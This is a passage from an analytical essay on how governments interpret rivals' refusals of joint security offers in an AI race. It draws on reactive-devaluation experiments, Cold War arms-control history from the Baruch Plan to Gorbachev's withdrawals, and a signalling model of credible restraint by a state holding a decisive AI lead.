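A state may also refuse a proposal because of who made it. Psychologists use the term reactive devaluation for the tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it. Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger proposed the idea in 1988, and Ross returned to it in *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (1995).

In an early experiment, Stillinger and her co-authors asked pedestrians in the United States about a plan for drastic nuclear cuts by both superpowers. They described the same plan to everyone but attributed it to different sources.

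| Supposed author of the plan | Share who thought it favoured the United States or was even-handed |
|---|---|
| President Reagan | 90% |
| Unnamed policy analysts | 80% |
| Gorbachev | 44% |

Attributing the plan to Gorbachev cut the share by 36 points compared with attributing it to unnamed analysts, and by 46 compared with attributing it to Reagan. Some of that drop may be sensible. A pedestrian who can't judge the details of an arms plan can reasonably treat the name as evidence, suspecting that a Soviet leader would propose terms that suited the Soviet Union. But a proposer whose terms are fair can face the same suspicion.

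*Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) found the same effect in a more bitter conflict. In the first of its three studies, Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli-written peace plan less favourably when told it came from the Palestinians than when told it came from their own government. In the second, both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side. Jewish hawks, who favour a hard line, also thought a proposal from a dovish Israeli government was relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, but Jewish doves did not. A leader can therefore face reactive devaluation from political opponents at home as well as from a foreign rival.

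The third study examined whether people interpret the same terms differently depending on who wrote them. That possibility matters for AI because the likely terms, such as "defensive system" or "dangerous capability", are vague, and a reader who distrusts the author will probably assume the most threatening meaning. Precise definitions would leave less room for this.

People can value an offer less simply because someone has made it. When Stanford University was considering how to withdraw investments from apartheid South Africa, researchers asked students to rate several plans. The students rated the plans, including the one the university eventually chose, more highly while they were hypothetical. A government might therefore learn more by asking a rival to rank several packages before it formally offers any.

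News of the rival's answer can change how the proposer's own public sees the offer. In *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction*, Israeli Jews read about a concession Israel had proposed and a report that the other side had either accepted or rejected it. Their opinion of the concession depended on which report they read. A public refusal may therefore make it harder for the proposer to offer the same terms again.

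None of these participants was negotiating for a state, and the experiments measured opinions of a plan, not decisions to refuse it. Officials have more time and expert advice, but they also have more reason to distrust a rival and need public support for whatever they sign.

### Bad faith, hawks and doves

Some officials not only discount a rival's offers but treat everything the rival does as a sign of hostility. In *The belief system and national images* (1962), the political scientist Ole Holsti studied how John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959, saw the Soviet Union. Holsti scored Dulles's public statements and found that when Dulles thought the Soviets were becoming less hostile, he tended to attribute the change to their weakness and failures, and his general opinion of the Soviet Union did not improve. Political scientists call this way of seeing an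 opponent the inherent bad faith model.

An official who holds this model believes that a hostile state would make friendly gestures when it was weak and unfriendly ones when it was strong. The official therefore learns nothing about a rival's aims from its friendly gestures, but takes each unfriendly one as confirmation of the original belief. An offer from the rival looks like a sign of weakness or a trick, and the rival's refusal of an offer looks like proof of hostility.

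Bad-faith beliefs are sometimes correct, and they can change. Ullrich, in *American Perceptions of Destalinisation*, found that Dulles and President Dwight Eisenhower changed their perceptions of the Soviet Union and its ideology, but only in 1956, three years after Stalin's death had set off enormous changes there. An AI race could be decided in less than three years.

In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) tested whether costly signals can overcome such beliefs. They ran two survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement, under which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme. Standard models assume that a costly signal means the same thing to everyone who sees it. In the experiments, however, the people most likely to revise their view of Iran were doves, who already trusted it more and needed reassurance least. Hawks were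 more likely to dismiss the signals, so opinions moved further apart.

In a hypothetical example, a dove is 70 percent confident that a rival is peaceful and a hawk is 30 percent confident. The rival makes a concession that is three times as likely from a peaceful state as from a hostile one. If both used that ratio, the dove would move to 88 percent and the hawk to 56, and the gap would shrink from 40 points to about 31. But if the hawk treated the concession as only 1.2 times as likely from a peaceful state, the hawk would move to 34 percent and the gap would grow to more than 50 points.

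Committees may not correct the problem. In a large experiment by Kertzer and coauthors, groups started with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and changed them less when new information arrived. The experiment concerned willingness to fight, not peaceful intent, but it gives some reason to doubt that a group of advisers will read an unexpected offer more openly than one person would.

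These findings weaken Drexler's inference in two ways. Hawks in the receiving government may reject an offer that more trusting officials would recognise as fair, so a refusal reveals less about the refuser than it seems to. Hawks in the proposing government will then read too much into the refusal.

### Warnings, threats and pressure to accept

Drexler wants the proposer to press a reluctant rival with warnings more than with threats. Schelling distinguishes the two by what the sender would do anyway. A state that promises to defend its own territory is giving a warning, because it would want to fight back if attacked. Promising a nuclear strike if someone attacks an ally is a threat, because the strike might be so dangerous for the state itself that it would rather not carry it out, and the rival may doubt that it would.

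If a state says "if you refuse, we will strengthen our cyber defences", it is giving a warning, because it would want stronger defences against a rival that was still racing. "If you refuse, we will cut off your chips" is a threat if the restrictions would hurt the state imposing them and it would impose them only to punish. Drexler argues that warnings may be more believable and less provocative than threats.

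Warnings are harder to distinguish from threats in a race, where each state is a large part of the danger facing the other. When Washington tells Beijing that continued competition risks national destruction, it is partly describing what its own AI programme might do to China, a risk it could reduce by slowing down. Beijing may hear "accept our terms or we will keep doing what frightens you", which is close to a threat even if Washington means it as a warning.

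A recipient also has trouble telling whether military preparations after a refusal are ordinary self-defence or something the sender had planned all along and needed an excuse for, because it can't see the sender's preferences. *Coercive Cooperation* describes such preparations in advance as a natural response to refusal, which would make the excuse easier to use.

Pressure also works only if the recipient believes that accepting the offer will end the pressure. If a state opens its data centres under the threat of sanctions and the proposer then demands control of its chip factories, accepting has weakened the state and gained it nothing. A state that expects further demands may refuse the first one, however reasonable.

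In a commentary published with the article by Blumstein and colleagues, Olivier Morin recounts the Ems affair of 1870, a famous case of a state demanding too much. France had objected to a Prussian prince's candidacy for the Spanish throne, and the Prussian king agreed to its withdrawal. The French ambassador then pressed for a commitment covering the future as well, which the king politely declined to give. His chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, who wanted a war, edited the king's telegram to make the exchange look harsh and sent it to the newspapers. France declared war within a week. The king's refusal showed no wish for war, but the French public saw only Bismarck's version.

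Pressure can also make a state's answer less informative. Suppose that without pressure, 90 percent of expansionist states and 20 percent of security-seeking ones would refuse. Under heavy pressure, some expansionist states give in and some security-seeking ones become suspicious, so the figures move to 60 and 40 percent.

| | Belief that the rival is expansionist after it refuses | Belief that the rival is expansionist after it accepts |
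|---|---|---|
| Without pressure | 82% | 11% |
| Under heavy pressure | 60% | 40% |

Pressure may still be worthwhile if the arrangement makes everyone safer, because the proposer would rather have a reluctant expansionist state under inspection than outside the agreement. But in this example, pressure raises the overall acceptance rate only from 45 to 50 percent, and the proposer learns much less about the rival's aims. A government that uses pressure to change a rival's incentives should not treat the rival's answer as a reliable test of intent.

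### Separating fear from hostility

A refusal is more informative when the proposer has already removed the peaceful reasons for it. Suppose a first refusal raises the proposer's belief that the rival is expansionist from 50 to 60 percent, and the proposer then addresses the stated objection and makes a second offer. Suppose also that, among states that refused the first offer, 90 percent of expansionist ones and 20 percent of security-seeking ones would refuse again. A second refusal would then raise the proposer's belief to 87 percent.

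Four follow-up moves can help, and each has replies that point towards fear or towards hostility.

| What the proposer does | Reply that suggests fear | Reply that suggests hostility |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a counter-offer | Terms that bind both sides and protect the refuser from a specific danger | No terms, or terms that bind only the proposer |
| Changes the inspections | Accepts checks that expose less but catch as much | Accepts only checks that would catch less |
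| Offers a small first step | Takes the step and discusses a larger one | Refuses even a step that would cost it almost nothing |
| Has a neutral sponsor present the same terms | Accepts what it refused from its rival | Refuses again without identifying a fault in the terms |

Asking for a counter-offer is the easiest of these moves, and even a suspicious government can use it. When Gorbachev announced the plan to abolish nuclear weapons, American officials debated whether to dismiss it as propaganda, but Reagan answered with a detailed proposal to test whether the Soviets were serious. A state that wants security should usually be able to describe an arrangement it would accept. It may hesitate if naming its terms would reveal its weaknesses, so a slow or vague reply is not strong evidence of hostility. An expansionist state can also make a counter-offer that looks reasonable but contains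 one condition it knows the proposer will reject.

The proposer should not simply weaken the inspections, since a state that planned to cheat would gladly sign. It could instead offer a choice between sealed instruments that catch violations reliably but report nothing else, and wider visits that make cheating easier to hide. A state worried about its secrets should prefer the instruments, while one that plans to cheat should prefer the visits. This test depends on both sides believing that the instruments work as described. A state that suspects they contain hidden surveillance devices might choose the visits even if it doesn't plan to cheat.

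Refusal of a small first step is more informative than acceptance. Suppose the step is an exchange of reports on AI accidents, which 10 percent of security-seeking states and 40 percent of expansionist states would refuse. A refusal would raise the belief that the rival is expansionist from 50 to 80 percent, but an acceptance would lower it only to 40, since most expansionist states would also agree to such a small step. The proposer would need to follow it with larger steps to learn more. Starting small also leaves more room for cooperation to increase. In a working paper, Han argues that the public should become more optimistic about an adversary's future intentions when it sees cooperation increasing, and less optimistic when it sees cooperation declining.

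A neutral sponsor directly addresses reactive devaluation. In a 1999 study, Maoz found that people judged a compromise proposal in the Arab-Israeli conflict more favourably when news reports presented it as an American appeal rather than a Palestinian one. The Reagan and Gorbachev experiment suggests how much the sponsor could affect what others infer from a refusal. If security-seeking states refused a plan as often as the pedestrians thought it favoured the Soviet Union, they would refuse 56 percent of the time when it came from a rival and 20 percent when the same plan came from unnamed analysts. If expansionist states refused 90 percent of the time in both cases, a refusal would raise the belief that the refusing state is expansionist to 62 percent in the first case and 82 percent in the second. Governments may not react as pedestrians do, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

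Few countries have the expertise to assess the most advanced AI systems, so it is difficult to find a sponsor that both sides consider neutral. A neutral sponsor also can't remove objections to the terms, since a plan that would leave a state in second place would do so whether the United States or Switzerland proposed it.

Even repeated refusals can't prove that a state is hostile, because it may be hiding its real reason. A government that secretly believes its AI programme is failing might rather look stubborn than admit it. The evidence of hostility is stronger when a state rejects several different offers, proposes nothing itself and builds systems useful mainly for attack.

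### Offers designed to be refused

All these tests assume that the proposer wants the rival to accept. A government may instead want a refusal, which it can use to blame the rival, win over allies or persuade its own legislature to pay for more weapons. It then has a reason to include a condition that no state in the rival's position could accept.

Suppose 95 percent of security-seeking states and 95 percent of expansionist states would refuse such an offer. A refusal would then reveal nothing about which kind of state the rival is. It could still mislead allies, voters and even officials in the proposing government who don't know how the offer was designed. The rival knows why it refused, and may conclude that the proposer was never serious.

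Sham proposals also make refusals of later offers harder to interpret, because a state that has seen several has good reason to suspect the next. If that experience raised the share of security-seeking states that refuse a fair offer from 20 to 60 percent, a refusal would again raise the estimated probability that the refuser is hostile to only 60 percent, instead of the 82 percent it would reach without that history.

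An outside observer can look for signs that a proposer wants its offer accepted. A serious proposer is more likely to raise the terms privately before announcing them, explain what would count as compliance, and change a condition when the rival gives a specific reason for rejecting it. It should also have planned what to do if the rival accepts. Publicity alone is weak evidence of insincerity, because a sincere leader may announce an offer to overcome opposition at home.

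A government can make an offer from mixed motives, and those motives can matter less than the terms. In November 1981 Reagan announced the "zero option", a proposal to negotiate the removal of all intermediate-range missiles from Europe. Wittner describes it as part of the administration's adaptation to the antinuclear mood of the time. Soviet missiles were already in place and the new American ones had not yet arrived, so critics suspected that Washington expected a refusal. Moscow did refuse, but in 1987 the two governments signed a treaty that eliminated these missiles. A government that suspects an offer is for show can therefore treat it as serious by accepting it or proposing specific changes, and the proposer then has to decide whether to honour its own terms.

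## Joint security offers in the nuclear age

The United States and the Soviet Union proposed joint security arrangements to each other throughout the Cold War. Historians can now read much of what the two governments were planning at the time, so they can compare what each inferred from the other's offers and refusals with what was true.

### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to place atomic energy under international control. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the offer for lessons about later technologies, including AI. The offer began as a report by experts working for two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. The experts proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and every plant with military uses. The authority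 would spread its plants across several countries so that no state would gain a large advantage if the system collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages once the authority existed.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan at the United Nations, made its terms tougher. The permanent members of the Security Council would lose their veto over the punishment of violators, and the process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this order as a hidden American veto, since the United States could learn what the Soviets had and then abandon the process, having given up very little.

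The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order of Baruch's. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. They would consider how to enforce the ban only after that, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office. The United States would therefore have to destroy its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building, whereas Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to reveal its secrets while the United States kept its bombs.

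The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* asked why the Americans could go on making bombs during most of the transition. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, raised a similar objection inside President Harry Truman's cabinet. He argued that Moscow had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. A member of the proposing government could thus see why even a peaceful state might refuse.

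Soviet records suggest that Stalin would have refused almost any plan. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway writes that Stalin had launched a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb. In October 1946 a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Within a month the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed adding inspections, and Stalin agreed. Holloway cautions that this attention to detail does not mean they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Gromyko later said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

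American motives were mixed. Zaidi and Dafoe find that the experts behind the original report believed in it, while Baruch was at best weakly committed and Truman had lost interest by the middle of 1946. After that, the administration negotiated only for propaganda. Historians disagree about Baruch. Many think he regarded the plan as the most the United States could safely offer and preferred no agreement to a weaker one, but others think he designed it as a propaganda ploy. So even with the archives open, it is hard to say what the United States intended.

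Overconfidence also made Washington less willing to compromise. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. But Groves controlled the secret information and used that control to shut down debate. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

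The Soviet refusal of the Baruch Plan was weak evidence of hostility. Stalin was determined to have the bomb, but a government seeking security would also have had good reasons to refuse. Some Americans still treated the refusal as grounds for war. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot called for an ultimatum to Moscow to accept the plan or face atomic attacks on its nuclear facilities.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. They can't imagine a monitoring scheme that would have given Washington enough information without Moscow seeing it as a threat to its existence. They think an agreement would have needed very different conditions, such as equal military power or fewer conflicts over Europe and Asia.

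The two sides never agreed on what the offer meant. In 1946, Molotov described it as a device for preserving the American nuclear monopoly. At the 1986 Reykjavik summit, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Reagan told Gorbachev that the United States had offered to give up that monopoly when it could have dictated to the whole world.

### The joker

In *The diplomacy of disarmament* (1960), the political scientist Joseph Nogee argued that both sides had learned to reject each other's plans without seeming to oppose disarmament. Each plan combined popular proposals with at least one feature that the other side could not accept, which Nogee called the joker. The proposer could then blame its rival for refusing. Nogee returned to these tactics with John Spanier in a 1962 book, *The Politics of Disarmament*.

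Nogee counted Baruch's demand that no state be able to veto punishment for violations as a "joker", a term the other side could not accept. The demand added little to American security, because if a state broke the treaty, the others could act in self-defence under the UN Charter without the Security Council's approval. The Soviet Union was well known to oppose any change in the veto, yet the United States never offered to drop the demand.

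Negotiations over the size of armies followed the same pattern for a decade:

- In 1948 the Soviet Union proposed that the major powers each cut their forces by a third. It had by far the largest army, so equal percentages would have left the West permanently weaker.
- In May 1955 it accepted almost exactly the ceilings that Western governments had suggested in 1952, but only if states closed their bases abroad. That would have meant dissolving NATO.
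- In 1956 the United States rejected those ceilings, which it had once supported, and proposed a limit of 2.5 million troops.
- In April 1957 the Soviet Union accepted 2.5 million as a first stage, but attached a much lower second stage. Washington then made its own later stages depend on political settlements.

Each side dropped a joker, a condition the other could not accept, only when it had a new one to replace it. An observer who counted concessions would have wrongly concluded that the two sides were converging and becoming more cooperative.

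Nogee allowed that some jokers may have been bargaining points or the result of unresolved disputes within a government, rather than tricks. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that Baruch oversold his veto demand to the American public, which left him little room to retreat. Nogee also thought that the Soviet Union used jokers more often because it was more opposed to inspections, but this was an American judgement made during the contest.

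A government's later handling of the clause is better evidence. In 1957 the Soviet Union accepted international control posts on its territory to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. The United States replied that a ban must also stop the production of nuclear material for weapons, which Nogee identifies as the joker. Washington formally dropped this condition early in 1959 and demanded only effective monitoring. In 1963 the two countries signed a treaty banning all but underground tests.

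Sometimes a rival can't accept an offer because of its central idea. At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange blueprints of their military installations and let each other photograph them from the air. The terms of this "Open Skies" plan were equal, but the Soviet Union would have given up more. Much of what Soviet aircraft would have photographed was already public, while secrecy was one of the Soviet Union's main defences because it hid the location of targets and how few long-range bombers the country had.

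Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, dismissed the plan as a way to spy. Declassified records later showed that Eisenhower had approved the U-2 spy plane eight months before the summit, and it began flying over the Soviet Union in July 1956. The United States was therefore preparing to take the photographs whether or not the Soviets agreed. Historians still disagree about whether Eisenhower expected them to accept. Nogee reports that a 1958 conference between the two blocs on preventing surprise attack broke up after thirty fruitless sessions. In 1992, after the Cold War ended, Russia and the United States signed a treaty allowing observation flights over each other's territory.

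### Renouncing biological weapons

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The United States ended its offensive programme and kept only defensive research. This completed act should have been more convincing than an offer, but Wright argues that Nixon renounced the weapons with the least military use while keeping the option to use herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam. An expansionist government might have made the same choice.

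The Soviet Union also appeared to favour a ban. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide to the American records, lists a conversation between the American and Soviet foreign ministers about Soviet proposals to outlaw chemical and biological weapons. In 1972 Moscow signed the Biological Weapons Convention and became one of its three depositaries. Soviet leaders then secretly broke the agreement and expanded their research, as Hoffman (2012) recounts in *Dead Hand*.

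The Soviet Union's role in the Biological Weapons Convention is the clearest Cold War case of a state proposing and joining an agreement it went on to violate. The convention had no inspections, so a state that planned to cheat gave up nothing by signing. Foreign governments could therefore learn almost nothing about Soviet aims from the signature.

The Soviet motive for cheating is also unclear. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme who defected in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and assumed that the American work continued in secret. If Soviet leaders thought the same, they may have cheated out of fear. But Alibek joined the programme only in 1975, and most of what outsiders know comes from scientists and managers in its civilian branch, who did not have access to the leaders' decisions. Whatever the leaders' motive, Nixon's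 restraint could not reassure people who had no way to confirm it.

### Reagan's offer to share missile defences

The closest precedent for Drexler's proposal came at Reykjavik in October 1986. Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was a research programme to shoot down nuclear missiles, partly from space. The Soviet government feared that a state with missiles and a working shield could strike first and then use the shield to stop the retaliation. Reagan told Gorbachev that the United States could not do this and did not want to. He proposed a treaty under which both countries would eliminate their ballistic missiles and the United States would share the benefits of its defences.

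Reagan's offer would in theory have made both countries safer, but the United States would have given up nothing at the start, and its promise to share missile defenses depended on technology that did not yet exist and on presidents not yet in office. Gorbachev said he could not take the promise seriously. He pointed out that the Americans would not sell the Soviet Union oil-drilling equipment or even milk factories, and said that sharing advanced technology would be "a second American Revolution". Reagan said he would abandon the missile-defense project if he thought others would not receive its benefits. Gorbachev replied that he did not think the president knew what the project contained.

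Both Reagan and Gorbachev appear to have been right. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006), a collection of American and Soviet documents, describes Reagan's offer to share the technology as apparently sincere, but also shows how little of the American government supported it. After the summit, the heads of the armed forces objected even to eliminating ballistic missiles, saying that the country would need large increases in conventional military spending to compensate. Gorbachev could therefore have believed that Reagan was sincere and still doubted that the technology would ever arrive.

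The talks failed over a narrower point. Both leaders were willing to stay in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences for ten years. Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI to laboratories during that time. The final American text, in the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks* (1986), would also have let both sides develop and test whatever the treaty permitted. Reagan later called SDI "the guarantee against cheating", in remarks collected by RRCHNM, a digital history centre. He saw a shield as a substitute for trust, but Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet adviser, said during the overnight talks that the American terms themselves required "an exceptional level of trust".

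At Reykjavik, Reagan inferred bad intent from a refusal, as Drexler recommends, and he was wrong. According to the Russian transcript, he told Gorbachev as they parted, "I think you didn't want to achieve an agreement anyway". Soviet records show that Gorbachev did want one. In his instructions before the summit, he repeatedly named the total elimination of nuclear weapons as his goal, and he was willing to make concessions to get there. On the flight home he said the meeting had made him more optimistic. By 30 October he had largely accepted Reagan's terms on missile defence research, but a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran was about to engulf the White House.

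American analysts had done no better before the summit. On the day Gorbachev told his staff to prepare for a breakthrough, they predicted in a White House briefing paper that he would be "coy." The archives also need careful reading, because leaders perform for their own colleagues. Two days after the summit, Gorbachev told the Soviet leadership that Reagan had "a caveman outlook" and then described the meeting as a breakthrough.

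Savranskaya and Blanton ask what would have happened if Gorbachev had accepted the offer to share. Washington would have come under pressure to deliver, probably against fierce opposition from its own military. Moscow would have learned far more about American intentions by accepting the offer than it did by dismissing it, but Gorbachev would have had to let SDI continue.

### From the zero option to a treaty

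Reagan's zero option of 1981 would have traded deployed Soviet missiles for planned American ones. *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, a chapter on the American negotiator Paul Nitze, notes that Soviet SS-20 missiles could hit every European capital while the United States and its allies had deployed no equivalent. The Soviet refusal therefore revealed little about Soviet intentions. American missiles began to arrive in Europe late in 1983.

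When Gorbachev moved towards the American position, American officials hesitated. In an oral history published by the US Army Corps of Engineers, the negotiator Edward Rowny recalled concluding that Gorbachev's January 1986 disarmament plan was "only for its effect on world opinion", because he had made it public. But the plan left British and French missiles out of the cuts, which Rowny thought would be a monumental breakthrough if it happened. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev said the Americans no longer seemed to like their own zero option. Reagan replied that he liked it a lot, but only if it applied worldwide. The Pentagon official Richard Perle had warned that the Soviets could move their missiles to Asia and bring them back whenever they wanted.

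Perle's objection could have served as a new joker, but Gorbachev removed it by agreeing to a worldwide ban. The treaty of December 1987 eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, with inspectors from each country watching the other. The basic idea had hardly changed since 1981, but both sides now gave up weapons they had deployed, and the Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many as the United States.

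Scholars disagree about why Gorbachev accepted. Some credit the American deployment, which gave Moscow something to bargain for, and others credit new thinking in the Soviet leadership. On either account, his acceptance was better evidence of his aims than Reagan's original proposal was of Reagan's.

### Osgood's steps and Gorbachev's

A state can also act first and negotiate later. In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one superpower announce a series of small conciliatory steps and carry them out on schedule. It would invite the other side to respond in kind but not require it to. Each step would be too small to endanger its own ability to retaliate, and the steps would grow as the rival responded.

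Osgood's plan avoids the joker, because the rival has nothing to reject. Its weakness, according to Kydd's theory, is that a hostile state can easily copy such small steps. The Soviet announcement in March 1958 that it would stop nuclear testing is an early example of this weakness. Nogee points out that the Soviet Union had just finished one series of tests and that an American series was about to begin.

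Gorbachev's first major step met similar suspicion. In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing, and it kept its moratorium going for about eighteen months while the United States continued to test. This was a greater sacrifice than the 1958 pause, and foreign scientists could confirm it with seismic instruments. But the moratorium removed no weapons, and Moscow could resume testing at any time, as it did in February 1987. At Reykjavik, Reagan said that neither a moratorium nor a complete ban was in prospect.

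Later steps reduced what the Soviet military could do. In 1988 Soviet troops began to leave Afghanistan. That December, Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the armed forces by 500,000 and withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. In 1989 he let communist governments fall across Eastern Europe without sending in troops.

Kydd applies the theory that costly gestures can build trust to Gorbachev's policies. Kydd's later book traces those policies from the missile treaty through the withdrawal from Afghanistan and the UN speech to the release of Eastern Europe. The theory fits the order of events fairly well. An expansionist Soviet Union would have given up little by adopting the moratorium, but pulling back tanks weakened the Soviet ability to invade Western Europe, and letting the allies go gave up the territory from which an invasion would start.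 An expansionist government would have found these later steps very hard to copy.

In January 1960 Khrushchev announced a unilateral cut of 1.2 million troops, more than twice as many as Gorbachev's, but it did little to calm Western fears. Khrushchev said that nuclear missiles would more than replace the lost firepower, so the cut looked like modernisation. Gorbachev's smaller cuts did more to reassure the West. They removed the units that NATO feared most, and they came when the Soviet Union was already destroying missiles under a treaty.

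### How quickly American beliefs changed

Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March 1983. In Moscow in the spring of 1988, he said he had been talking about "another time, another era". Gorbachev had privately urged him to say something of the kind. Reagan's change of mind took five years, about three of them with Gorbachev in power. The most costly signals, Gorbachev's UN speech and the troop withdrawals, came later and so cannot have caused it.

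Other officials were slower to be persuaded. President George H. W. Bush took office in January 1989 and ordered a long review of policy towards Moscow. That April, after the UN speech and the end of the withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US National Intelligence Estimate reported that analysts were still divided. Some thought Gorbachev's changes were mainly tactical and meant to give the Soviet Union a rest from competition. Others saw a fundamental change in how it understood its interests. Four years of gestures that required growing sacrifices had not settled whether the Soviet Union was security-seeking.

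Soviet economic decline gives the sceptics some support. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) complain that scholars have produced dozens of complex models of how ideas changed Soviet policy but only a few bare accounts of the economic pressures on Moscow. If the Soviet Union could no longer afford the competition, an expansionist leader might have retreated too, which would make the retreat weaker evidence of peaceful aims. Suri (2024), in *Explaining the End of the Cold War*, emphasises economic and social forces as well as Gorbachev and Reagan. That seems right, since economic decline made a retreat likely at some point but did not determine how fast or peaceful it would be.

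American leaders also seem to have watched Soviet domestic politics more closely than Soviet forces. They grew more confident that the Cold War was ending as they became convinced that Gorbachev held liberal values and that new institutions would protect those values after him. This fits the argument by McManus and her coauthors that domestic reform can reassure a rival. Such reform also answers Jervis's worry about successors, which troop cuts alone could not do. But the reforms, the missile treaty and the withdrawals overlapped, so it is difficult to say how much each contributed. Richard Bitzinger asked in the title of a 1994 article whether arms control had succeeded because of Gorbachev's unilateral actions or in spite of them.

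### What separated the offers that changed beliefs

| Case | What the state gave up before its rival had to act | Could the rival confirm it? | Effect on the rival's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Nothing | – | Deepened suspicion |
| Open Skies, 1955 | Nothing | – | Deepened suspicion |
| US renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | An offensive programme of limited military value | No | Apparently little |
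| Zero option, 1981 | Nothing | – | Little |
| Soviet test moratorium, 1985 | Eighteen months of tests | Yes | Little in Washington |
| Offer to share missile defences, 1986 | Nothing | – | Little |
| Soviet withdrawals, 1988–89 | Forces and positions useful for an attack | Yes | Large, but uneven |

The table omits the 1987 missile treaty because both sides acted together, but the treaty was also a success. American beliefs changed most when the Soviet Union gave up something that the United States feared and could see being removed. Nixon's renunciation failed because the Soviets could not confirm it, and the test moratorium failed because it left the Soviet arsenal intact.

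Sincerity made little difference. Reagan seems to have meant his offer to share missile defences, as did the experts behind the first version of the Baruch Plan, but neither offer persuaded Moscow. Promising mutual benefit did not help much either, since nearly every plan promised to make both countries safer. This weakens Drexler's claim that such a proposal makes the proposer more credible. The zero option suggests a more modest role for proposals. It revealed little in 1981, but it gave Gorbachev specific terms to accept six years later, and carrying out those terms did change minds.

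These are only a few cases, all involving the same two rivals. The successes came under one Soviet leader, during an economic crisis and a programme of domestic reform, so they can't show that the same gestures would have worked without those conditions. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the Baruch Plan as a single observation whose outcome one large shock might have changed, and warn that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

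Nuclear weapons also made restraint safer. Gorbachev could destroy missiles and bring tanks home because the thousands of warheads he kept would still deter an invasion. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the value of more weapons levels off once a state can retaliate after any attack, but they see no obvious point at which this happens with AI.

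## Why a lead in advanced AI makes assurances harder to believe

Gorbachev's withdrawals changed American beliefs partly because NATO could work out what the Soviet army could do without the tanks it had taken home. A promise about advanced AI has to cover a situation nobody has seen. If the United States promised never to use AI to dominate China, Chinese leaders would have to judge how it would behave after gaining a decisive strategic advantage, when China could no longer punish it for breaking the promise.

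In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI made doing so easy. They identify two obstacles, which they call the power-shift and type-shift problems.

### Power shift and type shift

The power-shift problem is that a promise made under one balance of power may not hold under another. The United States behaves as it does today partly because other countries can hurt it, so its present conduct is a poor guide to what it would do if they couldn't. Penalties can also shrink relative to a state's economy. If a state agreed to forfeit assets worth 10 percent of its annual output, and AI then made its economy ten times larger, those assets would be worth only 1 percent of its output. Other governments usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, but a dominant state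 might no longer need their cooperation.

Patell and Guest think some penalty for breaking a promise would remain. The United States could still outgrow its rivals and remain respected if it kept its word, but would have to rule as a tyrant if it didn't. They doubt this difference would be enough on its own to make a promise credible.

The type-shift problem is that a state's aims may change before it gains the advantage, perhaps because domination has come within reach. This is a sharper version of Jervis's worry about successors. No official has ever held as much power as the advantage would bring, so even a long record of moderation is weak evidence of how that person would use it. Adversaries may therefore assume the worst.

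### The model, step by step

Patell and Guest adapted their model from earlier work by Fearon and another political scientist, Robert Powell. One state is certain to gain a decisive advantage unless its rival stops it. The game has three steps:

1. The leading state, which knows whether it is security-seeking or expansionist, chooses how large a signal of restraint to send. The rival knows only how likely each type is.
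2. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to launch a preventive attack. An attack ends the game.
3. If the rival doesn't attack, the leading state gains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

The paper uses letters for the payoffs, but illustrative numbers make the results easier to follow. The table leaves out the cost of the signal.

| Outcome | Leading state, if security-seeking | Leading state, if expansionist | Rival |
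|---|---|---|---|
| The rival attacks | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| The leading state exploits its advantage | 0 | 100 | −100 |
| The leading state holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these numbers, the rival attacks if it thinks the chance of being exploited is above 10 percent.

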